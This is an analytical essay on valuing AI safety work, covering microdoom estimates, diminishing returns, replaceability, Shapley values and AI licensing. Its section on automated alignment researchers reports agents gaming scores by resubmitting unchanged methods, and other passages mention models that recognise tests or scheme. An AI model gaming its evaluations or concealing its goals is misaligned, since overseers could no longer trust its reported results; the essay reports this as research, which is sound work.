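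Tests of dangerous abilities can overstate how much a model would help someone in practice. The o3 model's result on the virology test suggested that AI could greatly help a novice in the laboratory, yet the Active Site trial found no significant benefit from the LLMs it tested. If a safeguard lowered a model's score on the virology test, we could not infer from that alone how much it had reduced the risk of an epidemic.

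Test scores are still useful. A bad score is more informative than a good one, because a safeguard that fails against a company's own testers will probably also fail against determined attackers. A good score shows that the safeguard can work under test conditions.

Bengio and colleagues, reviewing research published before December 2025, conclude that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice remains limited, partly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but outsiders have done little to check whether the companies follow them. One study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly.

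Efficacy also depends on compliance. If a filter stops 80% of the dangerous requests it screens, but only half of such requests go to models that have it, the filter stops at most 40% of all dangerous requests. Users who switch to an unfiltered model would lower that share further.

### Comparing projects with one another

Evaluators who distrust their estimates of risk can still compare projects. NunoSempere describes asking several people how much they value projects relative to each other, then placing the projects on a single scale. If they judge a monitoring project to be worth three times as much as a training course, the scale puts the project at 3 and the course at 1.

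This can help a donor choose between the two, but it cannot show whether either is worth its cost, because the units have no fixed size. If the course removes 0.01% of the risk, the monitoring project removes 0.03%, but if the course removes nothing, so does the monitoring project. NunoSempere adds that the method takes a lot of time and that it can be hard to see why people gave the ratios they did.

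He states his thresholds as the cost of lowering existential risk by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points. He would enthusiastically fund anything that does this for about $5.4 million. He gets this figure by supposing that funders of existential-risk work spend their whole $3 billion to $15 billion and remove the entire risk, which he puts at 7% to 30%. He would reject anything that costs more than about $3 billion per basis point, which is roughly the cost if tens of millions of people worked for about 16 years and lowered the risk from 100% to zero.

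NunoSempere's upper threshold is much stricter than break-even analysis. If we count only American lives, at $3.3 quadrillion in total, reducing the risk by one basis point is worth $330 billion, over a hundred times his limit. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $400 billion and reduces the risk by at least ten basis points. That is up to $40 billion per basis point, which passes their cost-benefit test but exceeds his limit. NunoSempere would reply that one should not necessarily pay what a thing is worth. He would pay $6,000 for good headphones if he had to, but he can buy excellent ones for less than $500.

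That is sound advice for a donor with cheaper options, but the upper threshold itself depends on the assumption that the giant project would be completely effective against a 100% risk. If the baseline risk were 10% and the project removed half of it, it would lower the risk by 500 basis points instead of 10,000. Each basis point would then cost about $60 billion, 20 times the threshold.

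## Research funding and diminishing returns

NunoSempere's lower threshold of $5.4 million per basis point is an average price, calculated by dividing a whole budget by the whole risk. A funder considering one more grant needs the marginal price, which is higher if the best projects were funded first. Suppose a fund's first $10 million lowers the risk by ten basis points and its second $10 million lowers it by two. The average is six basis points per $10 million, but a donor who adds a third $10 million should expect two at most. When returns diminish like this, average efficacy overstates marginal efficacy, the effect of the next dollar or researcher.

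### An estimate in microdooms

A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so averting a hundred of them lowers the absolute probability by one basis point. Averting one microdoom is worth $3.3 billion if only American lives count. In 2023 a contributor to an online forum used three models to estimate how many microdooms a person averts by choosing a career in AI safety. The contributor called the models extremely naive and assumed that the existential risk from AI was above 20%.

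In the simplest model, the field grows from 350 people to 10,000, this growth lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, and every newcomer contributes equally, from the 351st person to the ten-thousandth. Each of the 9,650 newcomers therefore lowers the risk by about 10 in a million, or 10 microdooms.

In a more cautious model, returns grow with the logarithm of the workforce, and an ideal workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. The 351st career then averts 49 microdooms. This figure follows if the curve starts from a single person, which implies that the first 350 people had already removed about 10 points of risk, a large claim about a field that was only a couple of decades old.

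The remaining model assumes that the 350 people already in the field are together lowering the risk by 10 percentage points, and that their individual effects follow a Pareto distribution in which a tenth of them account for 90% of the total. Someone at the 10th percentile averts 14 microdooms, the median professional 31, and someone at the 90th percentile about 270. The mean is 286, above what nine out of ten people achieve, because the top 35 would average about 2,600 each.

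The figure of 286 microdooms is 10 percentage points divided by 350 people. The listed percentiles fit a Pareto distribution so skewed that it has no finite mean (the average keeps rising as the group grows), so the assumed total sets the scale of every figure in the model. If the field had lowered the risk by 0.1 points instead of 10, the median professional would avert 0.3 microdooms. One reader noticed that the percentiles would not change if the ideal workforce were ten million people instead of 100,000. That is odd for an estimate meant to guide newcomers. It happens because the model contains no information about what an additional person would do.

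The contributor concluded that each additional professional averts at least one microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of doom. With 8 billion people alive, one microdoom corresponds to 8,000 expected deaths. The best global health charities need roughly $5,000 to save a life, so preventing that many deaths through them would cost about $40 million. All three models support the contributor's conclusion, but each assumes that safety work can reduce risk by 10 or 20 percentage points.

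### Why dividing by headcount goes wrong

Another online estimate of the value of AI safety careers gave researchers a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where their work matters, then divided that chance by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that this does not measure marginal impact, because the chance of success with 500 people is probably much more than half the chance with 1,000. The commenter preferred to assume that each doubling of total effort cuts risk by a fixed proportion, and mentioned 5 to 10%. A 5% relative reduction would lower a baseline risk of 10% by half a percentage point.

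If each doubling removes half a point, and we count from the first researcher, a field of n people removes

0.5 × log₂(n) percentage points,

and the next person removes

0.5 / (n × ln 2) percentage points, or about 7,200 / n microdooms.

In a field of 1,000 people, the next researcher reduces risk by about 7 microdooms, and in a field of 10,000 by about 0.7. The average reduction per person is much higher. A field of 1,000 has doubled ten times and removed about 5 percentage points of risk, or 50 microdooms per person, which is seven times the marginal figure. At 10,000 people the average is 6.6 microdooms, nine times the marginal figure.

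Averting even 0.7 microdooms is worth about $2.4 billion when only American lives count, far more than a researcher costs. Research can therefore be worth funding even if returns diminish steeply, provided that doubling the number of researchers lowers the probability of catastrophe by half a percentage point. If doubling has only a thousandth of that effect, adding one researcher to a field of 10,000 is worth $2.4 million, which may not cover a career's salary.

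A second commenter thought the correction was a quibble, because nobody has a realistic formula for how talent produces safety, and returns might increase for a while. For example, a researcher a hundred times better than everyone else could still fail alone, while an organisation of such researchers might succeed.

### Three possible curves

The shape of the curve matters more to a funder than that commenter allowed. The table compares three invented curves. On the logarithmic curve, each doubling of the field removes half a point. On the exponential curve, the reduction approaches a ceiling of 10 points, and each additional thousand people closes half of the remaining gap. On the threshold curve, the reduction stays small until the field reaches a critical mass of about 1,000 people, then climbs quickly towards the same ceiling. On all three, 1,000 people remove 5 points, an average of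 50 microdooms each.

| | Risk removed by 100 people | Risk removed by 10,000 people | Next researcher at 100 | Next researcher at 1,000 | Next researcher at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 3.3 points | 6.6 points | 72 microdooms | 7 microdooms | 0.7 microdooms |
| Exponential | 0.7 points | 10 points | 65 microdooms | 35 microdooms | 0.07 microdooms |
| Threshold | 0.01 points | 10 points | 3 microdooms | 75 microdooms | 0.03 microdooms |

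The average value per researcher in a field of 1,000 people is not enough to tell whether the next researcher is worth 7 microdooms or 75. On the threshold curve, the average understates the next researcher's value because each newcomer brings the field closer to critical mass.

If returns are logarithmic, the earliest money does by far the most good per dollar. Later money still helps, but the benefit of each extra dollar is inversely proportional to the field's total funding. A small donor should therefore look for neglected work, and a government can justify a large programme if the stakes are high enough.

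Jones's model uses an exponential curve, which is nearly straight at first, so at low spending each dollar reduces risk by about the same amount. As spending grows, the total reduction approaches a maximum, and each additional dollar reduces risk by less. With 10,000 researchers, adding one more reduces risk by a tenth as much as it would under the logarithmic curve.

If research needs a critical mass of people to be effective, funding ten more in a field of 100 achieves almost nothing unless other funders follow. Small donors would therefore do better to pool their money or persuade a government to fund the field. A government faces a nearly all-or-nothing choice, because half the critical mass produces much less than half the benefit.

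However, nobody knows where a threshold would lie, and this uncertainty makes the expected benefit logarithmic again in the number of researchers. Suppose safety research removes 10 percentage points of risk all at once when enough people have worked on it, and the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 doublings between one person and about a million. Each doubling then has a 5% chance of reaching the threshold, so it removes half a point of risk on average. A funder can therefore use the half-point rule without believing that progress is gradual, but must be willing to pay for research that will most likely fall short.

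### What other fields suggest

No data show how AI risk responds to research spending, so evidence about diminishing returns has to come from other kinds of research. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb reported in 2020 that doubling the density of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over some 20 doublings, each one took on average about 15% more researchers than the one before. They also found falling research productivity in agriculture and medicine.

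If each equal step of progress takes a constant multiple of the effort the previous step took, total progress grows with the logarithm of total effort, as the half-point rule assumes. A simple model of research gives the same result. Suppose researchers try many ideas and keep the best, and ideas become rarer by the same factor with each equal increase in quality. The expected quality of the best idea then rises by about the same amount every time the number of ideas tried doubles.

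The comparison supports diminishing returns more than any particular formula. Chips kept improving for decades without reaching a limit, but risk cannot fall below zero, so a logarithmic curve has to flatten eventually. Safety researchers also cannot say how far one good result lowers the risk, whereas chip makers could measure density.

These curves may also be too high. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that closer study of a charity's cost-effectiveness tended to uncover unwarranted optimism. GiveWell mostly assesses health programmes, where researchers can use trials to correct a bad estimate, but there is no comparable way to correct an estimate in microdooms.

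### The size of the field and its budget

The 2023 figure of 350 people is out of date. A 2025 count of AI safety organisations found about 600 full-time equivalents working on technical research and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy, up from about 400 in total in 2022. Several readers thought this count was too low because many academics work on safety outside organisations that use the label. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used a narrower definition and roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

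Growth in the field alone lowers the estimated effect of one more career. With 1,100 people instead of 350, the 2023 logarithmic model gives about 16 microdooms for the next career instead of 49, and the half-point rule gives about 6.6.

Funding has grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The main funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) together gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of these amounts are best guesses, and some grants appear twice. The totals also exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

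If each doubling of total effort removes half a percentage point (50 basis points) of risk, the cost of removing each basis point rises with total past spending. When the field had spent $100 million, the next 50 basis points cost another $100 million, or $2 million each, which NunoSempere would have funded enthusiastically. If the total is now $4 billion, the next doubling costs $80 million per basis point. That is 15 times his enthusiastic threshold, but still far below the $3 billion at which he would refuse.

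These prices assume that money gets spent on research, but at the moment it often sits unspent. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact and that it has more promising projects than people to work on them. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its grantmakers predicts that a new colleague would direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and writes that hiring one fewer person usually leaves that money unspent for another year. Extra donations to such a funder therefore achieve little that year. At $80 million per basis point, hiring another grantmaker would bring forward a risk reduction of about 37 microdooms.

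A reader replied that he could name five organisations able to absorb another $10 million. The grantmaker answered that some good organisations could spend more money productively, but with a return below Coefficient Giving's bar "on the current margin". Others were waiting for a review or wanted to find different funders. The grantmaker, who sees private information about the organisations, was making a professional judgement that returns diminish within them, not measuring how much risk they remove.

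### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems may ease some of the shortage if they can do the research themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that progress in alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, is "bottlenecked by human researchers". They built AI agents that outperformed human researchers on one open problem, which was to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

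In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner 2026). It covered ten common failures, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would correct it in a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and saw the model's scores on three to five public tests. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours. The experimenters rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one further test hidden from the agents.

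The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, with the smallest share for flattery and the largest for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They also improved results on the hidden test for all ten failures and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, and the human proposals closed 20%. These figures favor the agents because they compare the agents' best attempt with the average human one. The researchers also had no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents kept the best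 of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

The cost difference is harder to dismiss. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the graphics processor, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960 per failure, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full safety training.

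These results are test scores, and they have the weaknesses of any surrogate measure. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, and none of those attempts became a reported result. Another version of the paper has a more careful title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the evidence better because the agents could improve only what people already knew how to measure.

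The study also provides some evidence on the shape of returns. On flattery, 98% of the methods used the same published technique, so an additional agent would mostly have refined what the others were doing. But when the experimenters stopped the five agents from reading one another's results, the share of the gap closed fell from 23% to 17%. A group that shares its findings may therefore achieve more than the same people working apart, which could create a threshold. Each condition was run only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

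### Whether automation makes people and money more valuable

If returns to safety research are logarithmic, automated effort lowers the value of additional human effort. If agents did as much safety work as 100,000 people, then under the half-point rule the next human researcher would avert about 0.07 microdooms, a hundredth of what they would avert in a field of 1,000.

Money seems to go further when it funds AI agents instead of researchers. A million dollars buys about 6,700 hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour, or 250,000 hours of an agent's at $4, not counting computing costs. Funding agents also requires fewer grantmakers and no recruitment. If a budget bought 37 times as much effort, that would be more than five doublings, which would reduce risk by about 2.6 percentage points under the half-point rule.

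The weakest part of that calculation is its assumption that an agent's hour is worth as much as a researcher's on every kind of problem. Suppose failures that can be tested for well account for a fifth of a 10% baseline risk. Perfect automated research on them would only lower the risk to 8%. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research can be dangerous on problems that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets the agents' mistakes pass unnoticed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful that agents could do a huge amount of work on better ways to evaluate research. He adds that the analysis changes if the agents may be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing their own goals.

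People become more valuable if they can do what the agents cannot. In the August study, agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea, so people who mainly propose training methods for known failures may add less at the margin as agents take on that work. Discovering new failures and building trustworthy tests for them should become more valuable, since each test lets cheap agents work on another part of the risk.

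Computing power may become the next shortage. The August experiments were quick, but Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when AI systems work on a task for days, and expect that observing them will take many long runs. They worry that safety would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Even if research on both speeds up, there could be less time to find the dangerous failures. A donor who expects agents to take over much of the search for methods within a few years has good reason to pay for tests now, because the agents will need tests to improve their methods.

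## Counterfactual impact and replaceability

A grant or a career achieves less than it seems to if someone else would have done the same work. Its counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Estimates of marginal returns measure what AI safety gains from one more researcher, but not whether a particular person's decision to join adds one, because the post might otherwise have gone to somebody else.

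Suppose a $100 billion project removes 1% of the risk of AI catastrophe, but there is a 70% chance that someone else would have done it. Its counterfactual efficacy is then 0.3%. If the stakes are $3.3 quadrillion, accounting for replaceability raises the break-even probability of catastrophe from 0.3% to 1%. A funder who puts the baseline risk at 0.5% would support the project if they ignored replaceability and reject it if they accounted for it.

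This calculation assumes that the person or money displaced by the project does nothing useful instead. If r is the chance of replacement, and v is the value of what the displaced party does next as a share of the project's own value, then

counterfactual efficacy = e × (1 − r × (1 − v)).

If the displaced party does other work that is half as valuable, the project's efficacy rises to 0.65% and the break-even probability falls to 0.47%. If the other work is equally valuable, the chance of replacement makes no difference.

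### Researchers

80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the standard example, a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Someone else would probably have taken the job, so the surgeon's true impact is less than 100 lives. For this reason, the career-advice charity had sometimes suggested that the direct impact of a job is typically near zero. It now considers the size of the discount highly uncertain, because the employer might have hired nobody, and the best candidate may be much better than the next. If the runner-up would certainly have taken the job but done the work only 60% as well, the person hired still has 40% of the impact.

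The evidence on how easily people in AI safety jobs can be replaced is mixed. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should graduate in 2026. That suggests junior researchers are easy to replace, although many fellowships also take fewer people than they have room for, so turning down a place may leave it empty. Experienced research managers and heads of operations are scarce. One person who had hired for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, wrote that if the top one to three candidates had not been available, the team would often have hired no one.

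None of these observations measures what happens when a candidate declines an offer. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer, which takes little effort and would give better evidence than a general discount.

People also disagree about how to account for the runner-up for a job. A contributor to *counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, an online discussion, argued that a research assistant has no counterfactual impact if someone else would have done the job equally well. This is too strong if the runner-up goes on to do other safety work that would not have happened otherwise. If the runner-up instead takes a post that a third person would have filled, the impact depends in turn on what the third person does.

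### Grants

In *The fungibility question* (2024), GiveWell considers whether other funders would pay for drugs that protect children during the malaria season if it did not. It estimates a 20% chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would do so in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo. It considers those funders' other spending about 14% as valuable as the malaria programme. By the formula above, a grant keeps about 83% of its impact in Sokoto and 44% in Togo.

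When a reader asked where the 20% and 65% came from, a GiveWell employee called them "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell has sometimes checked such guesses by looking at what happened to programmes that it or a charity did not support. GiveWell's *revisiting leverage* (2018) notes that other funders paid for some of the bed-net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation considered but did not fund. AI safety funders could similarly record what happens to the proposals they reject.

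Research grants offer stronger evidence because it is possible to observe what unsuccessful applicants went on to do. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied successful and unsuccessful applicants to the US National Institutes of Health from 1980 to 2000. A standard grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of roughly 7%. Jacob and Lefgren suggest the effect is small partly because researchers who lose one grant find money elsewhere. The figure does not measure the value of the publications.

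AI safety researchers may have fewer alternative funders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money, and says it avoids whole groups of projects because of constraints on its public position. A donor who funds one of those projects probably displaces little other funding. If the donor instead funds something Coefficient Giving was about to support, Coefficient Giving can use its money for other grants, but the money may sit unspent for a while because its staff are short of time.

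### Practices that developers would have adopted anyway

A safety rule has no effect on a company that would have followed the same practice without it. Estimating a rule's effect therefore requires forecasting how practices would have changed without it, and health programmes show how easily such forecasts go wrong. In GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024), staff looking for errors in its research questioned an assumption, drawn from trials about 30 years old, that only 5% of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would get bed nets without a distribution campaign. Their first guess, based on recent plans, was that routine services would reach 25 to 50% of young children, which would make the campaign 15 to 30% less cost-effective. In several Nigerian states, vaccination had been rising by about five percentage points a year before a charity began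 encouraging it, while GiveWell had assumed a rise of 1.5 points a year.

There seems to be no comparable survey of AI developers. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, so a law requiring a framework would probably change little at those companies unless it also made them follow the framework. But some companies may adopt a practice because they expect a law, in which case some of what they seem to do anyway is an effect of the legislation.

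A rule can also lead developers to adopt a practice sooner. If a law requires a test two years before developers would have adopted it, and the risk is spread evenly over ten years, the law accounts for only a fifth of the test's risk reduction over the decade.

### An estimate for one career

In April 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania published an estimate of the value of a career in AI safety, expressed as donations to GiveWell's recommended charities. The student chose inputs meant to be sceptical.

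| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability of AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Share of that risk removed by each doubling of research effort | 5% |
| Working years before human-level AI ends the career | 3.6 |
| Work done, adjusted for inexperience | 1.7 researcher-years out of about 15,000 |
| Share of the work that nobody else would have done | 30% |
| People at stake, including future generations | 90 billion |
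| Cost of saving a life through donations | $4,000 |

The result was $13.6 million over the career. The student then reduced the value of donations, since advanced AI might either kill the people they save or have saved them anyway, and concluded that a donor would need to give about $5.1 million a year to do as much good. (Multiplying the inputs in the table, and dividing by ln 2 because the 5% is per doubling, gives only about $6.6 million, so the student's calculator presumably uses something else as well.)

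Lowering the probability of catastrophe to 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for extinction, halves the annual figure to about $2.5 million. The student reported that the figure falls to $1 million if each doubling removes 3% of the risk, but it is close to proportional to the share of risk removed, so it should be about $3 million. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive would divide the figure by 11.

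The 30% matters just as much, because at 3% the career would be worth about $500,000 a year. The student called the 30% a judgement call and supported it with figures from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, where applications were growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. Those figures could equally mean that each post has more potential replacements. On the other hand, the estimate omits the value of what the displaced candidate does next. If that were half as valuable as the work in the post, the 30% would become 65%.

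In May a member of Samotsvety, the forecasting group to which the student had attributed the 0.75%, pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. The forecast of when human-level AI would arrive was also misdated: it was from 2023, not January 2026. The student had used an AI model to find sources, could not remember where the 0.75% had come from, and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. The student now endorses the result only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Using 25% would multiply the result by 33, but the effect of each doubling and the chance of replacement would still be guesses.

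### Sharing credit with Shapley values

When a result needs several people, each of them can claim credit for all of it. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of two donors who have $1,000 each and a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. The project needs both donors, so each has a counterfactual impact of 15. Added together, their impacts come to 30, twice the good the project produces.

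The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides credit among participants so that their shares add up to the total. One way to calculate a participant's share is to average the amount they add on joining across every order in which the participants could join. If Alice joins first, she adds nothing and Bob adds 15. If Bob joins first, he adds nothing and Alice adds 15, so each gets an average of 7.5.

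The double counting can affect policy. If a researcher's safety test and a regulator's power to enforce it together lower the risk by one percentage point, and neither works alone, each can claim a benefit of $33 trillion. A legislature that added up their reports would expect a benefit of $66 trillion.

Sempere recommends Shapley values for making decisions as well as for dividing credit. Alice and Bob, for example, could jointly fund a project that is worth 15 units and needs them both, or each could fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If each expects the other to give to the joint project, each counts an impact of 15 from giving to it too, and neither switches. If they compare Shapley values instead, each gets 7.5 from the joint project and 10 from a separate one, so both switch and the total rises from 15 to 20.

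However, if Bob has already paid and can't get his money back, Alice should complete the joint project, because 15 is more than 10. Toby Ord, quoted in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, suggests using Shapley values only while the other people's decisions are still "live". Some defenders of the method reply that a correct calculation would treat Bob's payment as fixed anyway. Replaceability causes a similar problem. Another reader imagined a choice between a project that saves three lives and is 99.9% certain to get other funding, and one that saves a single life and would otherwise get none. Half the credit for three lives is more than one life, but the donor does more good by funding the second project.

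*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues that counterfactual reasoning can also discourage worthwhile work. Suppose three teams are trying to make a vaccine, and each has a 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. Those chances add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. If all three teams judged their work by the 12.5%, they might all give up.

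Shapley values can produce the opposite error. In a reader's example, a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. The expected gain is 2 with one or two teams but only 1 with three. Each team's Shapley value is still positive with three teams, so all three go ahead if a positive value is reason enough to start. The reader suggested that the teams should agree on how many will try.

When others' choices are settled, break-even analysis should use counterfactual impact, because efficacy is the difference an action makes. Shapley values are more useful for checking whether several funders have claimed the same reduction in risk. However, they require an estimate of what every possible combination of participants would achieve, which is why Sempere ruled them out in a 2026 review of funding thresholds.

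### "Others would build it anyway"

Replaceability also applies to harm. Some people defend a safety-minded company that builds frontier AI by arguing that rivals would build the same systems anyway, so the company adds little danger. They also argue that a company at the frontier can do useful safety research, set better norms and lobby for regulation with more authority.

One participant in an online debate imagined someone at Anthropic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% if Anthropic builds human-level AI first, and at 30% if another company does. If Anthropic has a one in four chance of being first, its participation lowers the overall risk from 30% to 26.25%. But if the extra competition makes the other companies rush, and their risk rises to 35%, the overall risk returns to 30%.

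The argument therefore holds only if rivals would probably build equally dangerous systems about as soon without the company, and if the company does not make them faster or more careless and stays more cautious than they are. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that openly available models are only months behind the best ones. This supports the claim that others would follow, but it is weaker evidence that they would have built such systems as quickly with one fewer competitor.

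Critics dispute that the company can stay cautious. One argues that a safety-minded developer depends on investors and suppliers of computing power, so it must behave much like any other business. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on whether to work at such a company, credits these companies with some landmark safety research. But it argues that they will also use that research to make AI more powerful where they can, and that one more safety researcher there is unlikely to improve the odds substantially.

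Even if most of the risk a company adds would have arisen without it, the remainder can be a large harm. If a company's systems directly add one percentage point to the risk, and 90% of that would have happened anyway, the remaining 0.1 points is an expected loss of $3.3 trillion. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about careers, and apologised for having used replaceability as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It adds that on most non-consequentialist moral theories, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to. Another critic, writing about AI companies, said he would ask anyone who was about to kill him to stop, even if someone else might do it instead.

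Every company can also use the argument to excuse itself. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a harmful AI model, where the first release does all the damage. Each can truthfully say that the others would have released it anyway, so each person's counterfactual harm is zero, though together they caused all of it. Shapley values assign each person a tenth of the harm. If the other nine have made an irrevocable decision to release, one person prevents nothing by holding back. But AI companies watch and respond to one another, so a company that could persuade its rivals to stop should compare the outcome of going ahead with the outcome if everyone stops, as well as the outcome if it stops alone.

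## How much licensing reduces catastrophic accidents

The argument that rivals would build a dangerous system anyway loses much of its force if every rival needs permission too. A licence is permission that a regulator can refuse or grant with conditions. The efficacy of an AI licensing scheme is the product of three shares:

- coverage, the share of the total risk that comes from developers who need a licence
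- detection, the share of their dangerous systems that the regulator's review catches
- correction, the share of the caught systems that developers then make safe or abandon

If coverage is 70%, detection 40% and correction 50%, the efficacy is

0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14, or 14%.

At 14% efficacy, licensing reduces a 10% baseline risk to 8.6%. For the $200 billion licensing scheme in the earlier table, an efficacy of 14% instead of 5% lowers the break-even probability from 0.12% to 0.04%. Each share should count only what the licence changes, so the correction share should exclude faults that developers would have fixed anyway.

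These percentages are invented, but under the formula, licensing's efficacy can never exceed the smallest of the three shares.

| | Coverage | Detection | Correction | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 70% | 40% | 50% | 14% |
| Half of the covered risk moves to unlicensed developers | 35% | 40% | 50% | 7% |
| Reviewers miss nine dangerous systems in ten | 70% | 10% | 50% | 3.5% |
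| Regulator can block almost any system it finds dangerous | 70% | 40% | 90% | 25% |
| Strong power to block, poor detection | 70% | 10% | 90% | 6.3% |

Detection would probably be the weakest of the three for AI. A few companies build the most capable systems, so a licence could cover much of the risk, at least until openly available models catch up. If a developer cannot correct a fault, the regulator can still refuse the licence. But the regulator has to know about the fault, and no accepted test shows whether an AI system would cause a catastrophe. Reviewers can test only for the failures they have thought of, and a good result is less reassuring when the model can recognise a test.

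Detection also has to be measured by the share of risk caught, not the number of systems. Suppose ten systems are dangerous, and one carries half of the risk while the other nine share the rest equally. A regulator who catches four of the nine has caught 40% of the systems but only 22% of the risk, so the efficacy drops from 14% to about 8%. The formula also leaves out what developers do before they apply. If the prospect of a review led them to remove a tenth of their risk in advance, the efficacy in the starting example would rise to about 20%.

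### Reactor licences

American nuclear power offers some of the most direct evidence on licensing a dangerous technology. A utility needed a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to operate it. Benson's *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (2022) tests whether reactors that waited longer for an operating licence were safer in operation. He measured safety by the reports that operators must file about events such as unplanned shutdowns, failed safety systems and excessive releases of radiation. He compared 115 reactors from 1984, when the reporting criteria were standardised, to 2020.

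Among reactors of similar age and size, a 1% longer review was associated with 0.4% fewer reports. Reviews averaged 21 months for licences granted before a 1971 court ruling that required fuller environmental assessments, and 82 months for applications filed after it. Benson estimates that an increase of that size is associated with 42% fewer reports. His alternative analyses imply reductions of about 31% to 50%.

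Benson does not claim that the longer reviews caused the improvement. Every reactor needed a licence, so he could compare only long reviews with short ones, and a long review was not always a strict one. Two reactors at Watts Bar, for example, waited many years because their owner had suspended construction. States that opposed nuclear power also tended to prolong reviews, and might have watched the plant more closely afterwards. Benson adjusted for state politics and the builders' experience, but he had no data on the quality of construction. Poor construction could have lengthened the review and made the reactor less safe, which would hide some of the benefit of a strict review.

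Two other results in the same paper make a large effect harder to believe. Reactors that started operating later were no safer by this measure, although many had been through longer reviews. The typical reactor also filed 97% fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984. Most of these reactors already had their licences in 1984, so review length cannot explain the fall.

History provides better evidence of how licensing corrects applicants' plans. Benson found no case of the regulator rejecting an application. Some utilities withdrew theirs, and two early proposals, at Bodega Bay in California and Ravenswood in New York, ended after the regulator's staff signalled that they were unlikely to approve them. Applicants routinely made the changes that staff asked for, and the average reactor's final safety report went through about 31 amendments, though some were made for other reasons. A regulator that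 never refuses a licence may therefore still have considerable influence if applicants believe it could refuse.

Detection was less reliable, even after decades of experience with the technology. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the industry's regulator, reviewed near-misses at American reactors in 2012 and found that many involved design or operating problems that had existed for years, sometimes decades. The plants' own tests and inspections should have found these problems. The group wanted the regulator to check whether its routine inspections could have found them too. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the regulator's staff must use professional judgement to decide whether an issue is a violation and how serious it is.

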